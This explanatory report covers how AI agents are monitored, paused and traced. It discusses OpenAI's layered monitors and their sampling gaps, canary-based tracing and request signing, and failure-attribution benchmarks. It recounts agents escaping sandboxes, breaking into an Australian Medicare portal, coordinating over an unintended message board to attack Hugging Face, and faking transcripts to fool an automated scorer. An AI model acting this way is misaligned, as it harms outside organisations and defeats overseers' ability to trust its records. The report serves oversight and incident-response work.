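The system therefore checks very small units first and examines more text only when something looks wrong. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the classifiers check every token, the short piece of text that a model produces at each step. The investigator in the third layer can read across an agent's context windows, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. This helps on long tasks, where an agent that runs out of space continues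 from a summary of its earlier work, which may omit an instruction that the agent later breaks.

OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag to the second layer. In the example with a million sessions, this would add about 49,500 sessions to review and include, on average, 0.25 of the five harmful sessions that the probes missed. The sample is therefore unlikely to catch any given case, but over time it can show whether the probes consistently miss some kind of behaviour. OpenAI sends all activity from training runs for the most advanced models and from internal use of Codex, its coding agent, directly to the second layer without using the probes.

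For those two uses, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever it summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 180 actions between checks, so this monitoring can limit damage but cannot replace a rule that blocks a deletion in advance. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, therefore treats blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate protections.

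All this checking takes a lot of computing power. In August, OpenAI estimated that it adds about 20% to what the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security. False alarms are still a problem. Diario TI reports that only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night. Alerts from most other monitored work reach staff only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned alerts off for internal Codex use.

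Anthropic relies more on reviewing transcripts afterwards, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), which draws on the company's August risk report. Its monitors are weaker models than the ones they watch, and for some of the traffic they review only a 0.2% sample. If the same problem occurred in 500 of those sessions, the chance of reviewing at least one would be about 63%. Such a small sample can reveal a common problem but will usually miss a serious one that occurs only once. Incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations fell within this lightly sampled traffic.

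Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's monitoring layers can react in time. When the company replayed records of the Hugging Face incident, the monitors alerted its security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation of this result. It also reports that OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors on the evaluations where the incident began, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped.

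### How much to stop

Blocking one command is the least disruptive response, but a persistent agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Pausing the session prevents that and preserves its context for inspection. If the problem could return in the next session, for example because the agent's memory file contains a malicious note, the company should suspend the agent. If the fault is in something many agents share, such as the model or the network, the company may have to halt the whole deployment.

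False alarms make broad automatic responses disruptive. Suppose a company runs 1,000 sessions a day, its monitor wrongly flags ten of them, and a person takes 30 minutes to clear each alarm. If an alarm pauses only the flagged session, ten sessions each lose half an hour. If every alarm halts the whole deployment, all the agents could be idle for five hours a day. It therefore makes sense to automate narrow pauses and leave broad ones to people, unless waiting for a person would be more dangerous than halting the deployment unnecessarily.

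OpenAI's monitor for outside customers can pause a conversation and automatically alert business customers, but OpenAI's staff do not routinely review the cases. The system currently covers only tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity. The monitor may also have access to less of a session if the customer's contract prevents OpenAI from keeping data.

OpenAI suspended internal use of the long-running model only, added the new safeguards and then let some staff use it again. From then on, the monitor could pause a single session without stopping all use of the model.

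OpenAI began a much broader pause on 20 September, after a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be closed. The model had exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

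The monitor had found the problem in one run, but stopping only that run would have left the faulty setting in place for any other model that trained behind it. The scope of a response should therefore depend on how far the cause extends, which may be far beyond the session where the monitor noticed the problem. When the cause is still unclear, a broad pause gives investigators time to find it but also stops a lot of harmless work.

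A company can still narrow the pause as it learns more. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its advanced models in research clusters from doing any work that could run code or reach the internet through tools. Help Net Security reports that the company set up a more restricted way to run code and assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. In August, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for OpenAI to move them to more secure environments.

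OpenAI's August rules expected staff to pause the affected activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary was false. By late October, the company was working on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed the alert. It has also built a "Control Room", which IT之家 says can stop a research workload's model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into each project. But a script the agent has already started may keep running without the model, and the company would have to stop it separately.

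## Tracing an agent seen from outside back to an account

OpenAI can stop one of its own sessions because it runs the model and can identify each session. When somebody else's agent floods a website with requests, the website's owner cannot stop the session and may not know which company to contact. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difficulty to evidence being split between two parties.

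The website records what the agent did there, and the model provider stores the agent's prompts and replies under a customer's account, but neither can link the two records on its own. If the website's operator complains that an agent overloaded its price server at 02:10, the provider cannot quickly find the right session among all those active at the time.

Human attackers cause the same problem. Investigators can solve individual cases by combining platform records, payment trails and court orders, but Chocron and colleagues argue that this takes too long when agents can cause incidents at machine speed.

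### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental internal model on research questions. One task was to find government spending per person on skin-condition medicines in the Australian state of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. There it found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It copied internal files and unpublished aggregate statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent opened patient records.

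Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Australian Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5am | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident |
| 10 September, 2:42am | OpenAI emails a mailbox for security tips from the public |
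| 11 September, 2:12pm | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, see the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability |

The delay was 83 days, though most reports say 84. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, for example, counts from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Using either country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

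OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice, and about four more to tell anyone in Australia. It attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Better tracing would not have shortened that delay much, because OpenAI already knew whose agent it was.

Services Australia ran the health portal that an OpenAI agent hacked, but it did not notice the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's investigation would examine why. OpenAI was both the model provider and the deployer, so it could see more than a model provider normally can. Even so, it found the incident only in a review of "billions" of past runs, which it began after the Hugging Face incident. The government learned whose agent it was because OpenAI chose to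 disclose it. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that such notifications were at their own discretion.

OpenAI's account also changed. In its September email, the company reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but IT-Online's summary of its later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. OpenAI apologised in the statement for both the access and its response. The review had found activity at three other Australian bodies. At one, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents downloaded apparently public statistics through third-party browsing and download services, so the institute's logs would probably point to those services and not to OpenAI.

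OpenAI's chief strategy officer later told a parliamentary committee that real-time monitoring had allowed the company to report another unauthorised access to the New South Wales government within 48 hours. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) adds that Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face incident and found no similar cases on Australian sites. These results are useful, but outsiders cannot check them. The government published its own review's recommendations in November but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a blog post that cites the Guardian. It is therefore unclear what an investigator could have learned from the portal's logs.

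### Placing a signal that the provider can find

Chocron and colleagues propose a way for the party affected by an agent to start tracing it. An agent usually passes what it reads to its model, so an outsider who controls some of that text can insert a distinctive signal, which the paper calls a canary, for the model provider to look for later. A watermark, by contrast, is placed in the agent's output and at best shows which model wrote a text. It does not identify the account, because thousands of customers may use that model.

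The outsider does not contact the provider directly. An authorised body, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, makes the request for them. Suppose an agent keeps sending false refund claims to a shop's support chat:

1. **Place the signal.** The authorised body works out what the agent reads and has the shop include a new case number, `RMA-7T4Q19`, in its next reply.
2. **Note the time.** The agent receives the reply at 14:03:10. To allow for delays and inaccurate clocks, the body chooses a window from 14:02:40 to 14:03:40.
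3. **Search the logs.** The body sends the case number and the window to every participating model provider. Each one searches the text that its customers' sessions sent to the model during that minute.
4. **Act on a match.** A provider that finds the case number can warn the account holder, slow the agent down or suspend the account. It can also give the account's details to the authorised body if the law allows.

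The provider runs the search itself, so the requesting body does not see anyone else's sessions. The provider is supposed to verify each request, limit how many it accepts and keep a record of them. It also keeps each request secret from the deployer.

Placing the signal is easy when the agent accepts messages. If it only visits websites, the authorised body has to predict where it will go next, plant signals there and set up an alert for when something reads them. An agent that crawls a company's servers in order is fairly predictable. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the signal and the search finds nothing, but this does not by itself implicate anyone else.

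The signal doesn't always have to be planted. Chocron and colleagues also accept any piece of the agent's input that is long enough and unique within the window. The list of internal files that the Medicare server returned might have qualified. Services Australia could have asked providers to search their logs for that list, but only if it had noticed the intrusion while they still had the logs.

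### Lexical signals, semantic signals and the m-of-k rule

The case number is a lexical signal, meaning an exact sequence of characters. The provider can find it with an ordinary text search, and a long random code will almost never appear in an unrelated session. But the signal is lost if the text changes on its way to the model. This can happen unintentionally, for example when speech recognition mishears a code or an agent summarises a web page before passing it to the model.

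A semantic signal is a property of the content, such as its meaning, style or structure. It could be a caller's mood together with how they frame their problem, or the layout and purpose of a web page. These properties usually survive a summary or a paraphrase. The provider finds them with a classifier, a small program that estimates whether each property is present.

Many unrelated sessions will also contain an angry caller, so a single property is not enough to identify an account. The authorised body therefore lists ordinary properties, picks k of them at random, keeps the choice secret from the agent's deployer and includes all k in the content. The provider reports a match if its classifier finds at least m of the k in a session.

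Raising m, the number of planted properties required for a match, reduces false matches but also misses more of the right sessions. Suppose five properties are planted (k = 5), the classifier detects each one 90% of the time, and each seems to be present in 20% of unrelated sessions. If these events are independent, requiring three of the five properties finds the right session 99.1% of the time and wrongly matches 5.8% of unrelated sessions. Requiring four lowers these figures to 91.9% and 0.7%.

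### Tests in conversations, on web pages and in hacking exercises

Chocron and colleagues first tested lexical signals with deployers who do not try to avoid tracing. The search found every reference code they placed in a conversation and every random identifier they planted in a server's response during a hacking exercise. Web pages were harder because agents often strip or summarise them. When a language model extracted the page's content first, each type of visible code reported in the paper still reached the agent's model more than 60% of the time.

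They then tested semantic signals, planting five properties in every case. Recovery is the share of marked sessions that the search found, and the false-match rate is the share of unmarked sessions that it wrongly reported.

| Setting | Material | Unmarked items searched | Matches required | Recovery | False-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Synthetic chats of twelve turns | 180,000 | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
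| Web | Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web | About 200,000 | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber | Attempts by an agent to solve 15 hacking challenges | 150 | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

The recovery rates are similar, but the false-match rates differ greatly. On the web, requiring all five properties reduces the false-match rate to 2.0% but also reduces recovery to 86.3%. The cyber false-match rate is imprecise because one false match among 150 sessions changes it by about 0.7 percentage points.

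The marked web pages and cyber sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text. Chocron and colleagues did not compare sessions of equal length, so they cannot say how much of the recovery came from the planted properties alone. One small language model wrote all the conversations, and real customers may write in more varied ways. Deliberately rewriting what the agent reads lowers recovery, most of all in conversation.

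### What happens with 100,000 sessions

Chocron and colleagues conclude that the protocol scales to practical searches of a provider's logs. Their conclusion is convincing for lexical signals. In their tests of up to 13,000 sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions. A search of 100,000 sessions would take about eight times as long as their largest test, and a provider could split it among many machines. Even at that size, a random code would produce practically no false matches.

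If 100,000 conversations are active in the window, a semantic signal with a false-match rate of 1.5% produces 1,500 wrong candidates. At most one session is the right one, so the provider would have to pick it out of about 1,500. The rates for cyber sessions and web pages would produce 3,600 and 10,600 wrong candidates, respectively.

In a stricter conversation test, the search had to find six of nine planted properties. The false-match rate fell to 0.20%, and recovery fell to 79.0%. Among 100,000 sessions, the search would therefore miss the right one about one time in five, and the provider would still have 200 other customers' sessions to rule out. To expect fewer than one wrong candidate, the provider would need a false-match rate below 0.001%.

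The provider ranks the candidates by the number of properties found, but under a three-of-five rule the only possible scores are three, four and five, so many candidates will tie. Narrowing the window also helps only up to a point, because a long session remains a candidate however short the window is. Asking several providers makes the problem worse. If five providers each search 100,000 conversations, they return about 7,500 wrong candidates in total, and four of the five lists cannot contain the right session.

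A second round with newly chosen properties would be more effective. If the errors were independent, only about 23 of the 1,500 wrong candidates would match again, while the right session would match both times in 93% of cases. But a customer whose chats resemble the planted style may match twice, so the list would probably be longer. The authorised body would also have to reach the same agent again during the same session.

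Chocron and colleagues present the result as a list for an abuse team to review, which seems the right way to use it. They say the threshold should depend on the consequences of a false match. A list of 200 sessions might be acceptable if the provider's next step is to compare each one with a transcript of the scam, but it would not justify suspending 200 accounts.

### Where the protocol cannot help

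The protocol covers only agents that call a model through a provider, so, like Chan and colleagues' visibility measures, it has a gap for self-hosted models. Chocron and colleagues argue that most capable agents still depend on hosted models, including those that criminals use.

Someone also has to notice the agent and give it content to read. In the Medicare case, nobody in Australia noticed anything for almost three months. An agent that has finished its task and shut down will not read a new signal, so investigators would have to rely on text it had already received.

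The provider must keep logs, search them honestly and report what it finds. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest provider, and their design does not cover a compromised one. That assumption is weakest when the provider is also the deployer. If Services Australia had sent a request in June, OpenAI would have been searching its records for evidence of its own breach.

A correct match still identifies only a session and an account at the provider. If the account belongs to the company with the ten data cleaners, its staff have to work out which of their agents the session belonged to. If it belongs to a reseller of access to the model, the reseller has to search its records for the customer. The session may also have come from someone using a stolen key.

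### Agents that declare themselves to websites

The search would be much easier if agents told websites who ran them. Web Bot Auth, which a working group at the IETF has been developing since 2025, is a way to do this with digital signatures. The deployer publishes a public key on its own website, and its agents sign their requests with the matching private key. A signed request might contain these lines, with the long values shortened:

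```
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example.com"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
  created=1796094000;expires=1796094300;
  keyid="poqk...";nonce="e8N7...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0...:
```

The first line gives the location of the public key. The second lists the parts of the request that the signature covers. These include the website's name, so nobody can reuse the signature at a different website. The second line also sets an expiry time, here five minutes after the agent signed the request. The website fetches the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, the website's owner knows which organisation to contact.

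Some large companies already use the method. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Amazon added signing to the browser it offers for agents. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, checks the signatures. But signing still seems to be uncommon in 2026. The Arkose Labs figures for customer-facing websites imply that at most 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions included signed requests.

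How the deployer assigns keys determines what a signature reveals about users. If all its agents share one key, a website learns which company's agent is visiting but not which customer sent it. This protects the customer's privacy, but leaves the website in much the same position as the database host whose log records only a shared service account. If every customer has a separate key, a website can recognise the same customer's agent on each visit, and two websites that compare keys can link that customer's visits without knowing the customer's name.

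The deployer could avoid this by using the `nonce` in the example, a random value that changes with each request. It could use one key for everyone and privately record which session produced each nonce. A website owner with a complaint would quote the nonce from their log, and the deployer could find the exact session without the 1,500 wrong candidates. Other websites would have received different values and could not link them. This requires the deployer to keep that record and answer the complaint.

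Signing is also voluntary, and a website that blocks every unsigned request to keep out scammers would turn away most legitimate agents too. The canary protocol works without the deployer's help, so it can trace some agents that do not sign. It also leaves ordinary users alone until somebody reports a problem, whereas a signing agent identifies its deployer on every visit.

For accidents, signatures may be the more useful of the two. If OpenAI's agent had signed its requests to the Medicare portal, Services Australia's log would have shown the company's name on 19 June, although someone would still have had to check the log. A signature might not have helped the Institute of Health and Welfare, because a third-party download service makes its own request and would not normally pass on the agent's signature.

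## Finding which agent in a group caused an outcome

Even after a complaint leads back to the right account, the company that owns the account may find that several agents worked on the task. In the case of the orders table, `archiver:07` sent the deletion command, but its task had come from `planner:01` through `cleaner:04`. A good log shows which agent acted last, but not which agent's decision caused the outcome. To determine that, an investigator has to work out what would have happened if one of the agents had acted differently.

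### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a company uses three agents to pay its suppliers. The planner reads an invoice and passes on the wrong account number. The checker compares the number with the invoice, misses the mistake and approves the payment. The payer is instructed to pay whatever the checker approves, so it sends the money to the wrong account.

The bank's log identifies the payer, the only one of the three agents that did its job correctly. The log is still useful for stopping further payments, because the payer holds the credential.

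A counterfactual test checks whether the outcome would have changed if one agent had acted correctly. The supplier would have received the money if the planner had copied the right number, and the payment would have stopped if the checker had noticed the mistake, so both agents count as causes. The payer does not, because it made no mistake to correct. It could have prevented the loss by refusing to pay, but it could prevent a loss on any payment that way.

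The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, can turn these answers into shares. For any group of agents S, let v(S) be 1 if the money goes astray when the agents in S act as they actually did and all the others act correctly, and 0 if it does not. With n agents, the share of agent i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every group S that does not contain i. In practice, this means starting with three agents that all act correctly, switching them to their actual behaviour one at a time, and noting which switch causes the loss. Three agents can switch in six orders. The planner's switch causes the loss in three of them and the checker's in the other three, so each gets half the blame.

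| Method | Planner | Checker | Payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the last action | Not named | Not named | Sent the money |
| Counterfactual test | A cause | A cause | No mistake to correct |
| Shapley share | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

These shares depend on what each agent was supposed to do. If the payer should also have compared the account holder's name with the supplier's, all three agents had to fail, and each gets a third. The company therefore has to decide what the payer's job was before calculating the shares.

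A counterfactual test can also find no cause. Suppose the planner takes the number from an outdated supplier list, and the payer replaces whatever number it receives with the one on the same list. Correcting only the planner would not help, because the payer would put the wrong number back. Correcting only the payer would not help either, because it would then pay the planner's wrong number. The Shapley value still assigns two thirds of the blame to the payer and a sixth each to the planner and the checker. But these shares don't show that the list is out of date, which is the most useful thing to know.

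Both methods become harder to use with more agents. An exact Shapley calculation for n agents can require evaluating 2ⁿ combinations, which is eight for three agents but over a million for 20. Agents also don't behave the same way every time, so a single logged approval doesn't show how often the checker would miss the same error. The company could test this by giving the checker the same wrong number 100 times. If it caught 95, the original miss was mostly bad luck, but if it caught only five, the check barely worked.

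### The Who&When benchmark

Researchers have tried to automate the counterfactual test by having a language model read the log of a failed run. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) created a benchmark for this, Who&When, in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They call an error decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. In the payment case, this rule would select the planner. It gives every failure a single answer, but it will rarely select an agent whose job is to catch other agents' mistakes.

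The benchmark contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that were trying to answer real-world questions. In 126 cases, an algorithm assembled the team of agents. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five agents. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

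Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, mainly with the model GPT-4o:

- **All-at-once:** The model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- **Step-by-step:** The model reads one step at a time and stops at the first mistake it finds.
- **Binary search:** The model decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

All-at-once was the best at naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy, and step-by-step was the best at finding the step, with 14.2%. Random guessing would have scored about 21% and 12%, so the best methods were well above chance for agents but only slightly above it for steps. Accuracy on steps fell to almost zero in the longest logs, which had around 100 steps or more. Naming the right agent is also easier than finding the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic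 Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can name the right agent but the wrong step.

The methods were more reliable across many failures than on single ones. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. This result can help a developer decide which agent to improve first, but it does not help a company find out why it lost a particular payment.

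### How far the results had moved by late 2026

Newer methods reconstruct how information travelled between steps before deciding where the run went wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model map which steps used the results of earlier ones. The model then lists suspicious steps and traces where each error came from and what it affected. Finally, it chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have saved the run. In one example, a browsing agent retrieved a correct table of films, but a second agent overlooked one film while comparing two rankings, so the final answer was five instead of six. DeFA chose the comparison step, as the human experts had.

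*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that similarly works backwards from the visible failure. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying to do the same thing without making progress. It selects up to four candidate errors and uses a model to judge, without rerunning the task, whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

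| Study | Failed runs tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best method for each column | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 text runs from Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

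The studies average their results differently, and Zhang and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to the task in half of their tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Still, the progress on Who&When is large, and better methods seem to explain much of it. EMFA achieved its best results with GPT-4o, the model from the 2025 study. When Deng and colleagues ran the old all-at-once method with three newer models, it found the right step in only 15% to 18% of cases. Newer models did help with binary search, which reached 32% to 38%.

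The 80.3% figure needs more caution. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as 12,326 failed runs that its creators made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the cases that then failed. The true cause is therefore known, but an inserted error can be unusually easy to find. All-at-once found the right step in about 70% of the Pro runs in Deng and colleagues' tests. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that in one part of the benchmark, choosing the last step with written reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time, because no written reasoning follows the inserted error. A real error, such as a planner copying a wrong account number, does not leave this clue.

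It also matters whether an agent introduced an error or only passed it on, as the payer did. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks the points where one agent uses another's result. In its example, a program correctly found that the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. Knowing which steps depended on each other had mixed effects on accuracy. Checking whether each agent had used its source correctly added 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four sets of runs where the paper measured this.

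Such a check requires a record of what each agent could see. The payer had a chance to notice the mistake if its context contained the correct account number. Many logs contain only the agents' outputs, but *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a benchmark, TraceElephant, that also includes the context behind every step.

Perfect accuracy may not be possible, because people do not always agree on what caused a failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) had three people label the critical step in each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.91 for runs averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for coding runs averaging 120. Some failures also have no responsible agent, so a method that must always name one would get them wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs and excluded 12 because the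 agent's behaviour had not caused the failure.

These tools identify the right step in about half of cases. That can help an investigator decide where to start reading, but the tools are not accurate enough to settle which agent was to blame.

### The Hugging Face incident

The benchmarks contain small teams whose failures usually harm nobody. In July 2026, investigators had to work out which of about 1,200 agents were responsible for a real attack. OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in exploiting software flaws, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work alone. Some found a way to use an internal server as a message board. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face.

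Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and at first nobody knew whose agents had carried it out. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack the next day. It made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Chocron and colleagues note that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic.

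OpenAI had seen earlier signs on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual activity and staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using an earlier message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. Many research workloads also shared one login to the server, and OpenAI removed that login from new workloads in early July.

The most detailed account of individual agents comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and used two main records:

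- **The message board:** OpenAI supplied a copy with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages, and they estimate that the agents sent over 70,000 in total.
- **The transcripts:** OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their written reasoning. It found most of them by searching for agents that had used the board.

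The investigators then traced messages to the agents that had written and read them. To check how much they were missing, they took 100 random messages and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts covered a little over 90% of it, because many had gaps. The transcripts also lacked times for actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct these approximately.

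This let them sort agents by how far each had become involved. An agent might have read the board without writing to it, written to it without joining the attack, or taken part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main period of the attack, over 90% joined. A few also had distinctive roles, which the investigators describe using the names from the board:

| Agent | Role |
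|---|---|
| `PHASEONE10841` | Started the main board and later asked there for Hugging Face credentials |
| `PHASEONE[big]` | Sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active, mostly for other projects |
| `38148c` | Found working Hugging Face credentials, then a way to read data from its servers |
| `JAN183411` | First ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers, then coordinated other agents |

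Agents also passed assignments to one another. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to `PHASEONE[big]`. But `PHASEONE[big]` was not one of the main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, so its influence on the group does not make it the cause of the attack.

It is hard to say which agent caused the attack. `JAN183411` ran the first commands, but it built on `38148c`'s work, and `38148c` had taken up a request that began with `PHASEONE10841`. Removing any one of the three might only have delayed the attack. Other agents had set up a smaller message board about six hours before the main one, and another agent quickly reproduced the method `38148c` had found. As with the outdated supplier list, there may have been no single agent whose correction would have prevented the outcome. The investigators could not test this by rerunning the agents because they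 had no access to the main model.

### What the investigators could not establish

Some of the agents had tampered with the evidence. Their reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts, so they developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. These were small, obvious tests, but the researchers could not rule out better-hidden cases. They also found attempts to delete messages from the board, which seem to have failed, though the researchers could not be certain.

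The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysis agents made mistakes that took time to discover, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception but are not confident that they would have noticed it.

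OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the cases they marked. The investigators did not examine how training produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

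### Whether one instance is the right unit

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same internal research model, and they shared their discoveries on the board. To decide whether the particular instance matters, an investigator can ask what a fresh copy of the same agent would have done in its place. Over 90% of the active agents joined the attack, so a fresh copy that read the same messages would probably have joined too, and naming the 700 agents one by one explains little about why the attack happened.

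Describing the group explains more than singling out one agent. The board let agents combine results that none of them would have achieved alone, and some agents gathered information for the others even though this ruined their own chances of completing a task. OpenAI could have interrupted all of this by closing the board, without knowing which agent was which. Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because something outside them shut them down. The attack then slowed sharply, but so many other agents stopped at the same time that nobody can tell how much of the slowdown came from losing the coordinators.

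The cause may also lie in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, its research model had trained during a period when agents could already use an unintended message board, so every instance of the model may have started with the same tendency. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had practised collaborating during some of their training, which could also explain why they followed each other's requests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific training runs. If it can, disabling an instance would achieve little, because the next one would behave the same way.

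The cause may also be the configuration, meaning the instructions, tools and tasks that the agents shared. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the required way. The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. *TRACE* (2026) describes a more ordinary case from a test of agents that process invoices. A shared instruction file contained an old limit of $50,000 instead of $25,000, so an agent sent a $45,000 invoice to the wrong department. Any agent that followed the file would have done the same, so the company would need to correct the file.

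Individual instances still matter where agents behaved differently. `38148c` made two of the discoveries the attack depended on, and it is not clear that a random copy would have made either. The LessWrong version of the report also describes an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and decided not to take part. A company that treated the group as a single actor would miss both. It also could not have calculated that over 90% of the agents joined, because doing so requires telling them apart. It therefore makes sense to record every instance, even when the group, the training or the configuration turns out to explain the outcome.

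### Deciding who has to act

Reid and colleagues organise their framework for multi-agent risks around who can correct a problem once its cause is known. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent and can change the whole system. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, but none can control the others' agents. In open environments, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. The agents in the Hugging Face incident started under OpenAI's sole control and ended up on the servers of a company that could block them but not shut them down.

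Reid and colleagues identify who could act on each risk they discuss, and they say standards for agent identity are still missing. A company can likewise decide who should act on risks from its own agents before anything goes wrong. For the three payment agents, it could name one person to keep the supplier list up to date, another to set and test the checker's rules, and a third who can stop the payer at any time. It could also give each running copy its own identifier and record which version of the list that copy used. After a wrong payment, the company would then know whom to call about the list, even if nobody could agree on how to divide the blame between the planner and the checker. Legal responsibility for the loss is a separate question.

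## What agent records reveal about people, and technical ways to limit it

A log of every step the three payment agents take would mostly contain invoices and account numbers, but a similar log for a personal assistant could describe much of somebody's life. Chan and colleagues argue that if agents replace people in enough activities, information about the agents might amount to information about their users. Agents may be easier to watch than people, because a single deployer handles everything they do.

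### What a booking reveals

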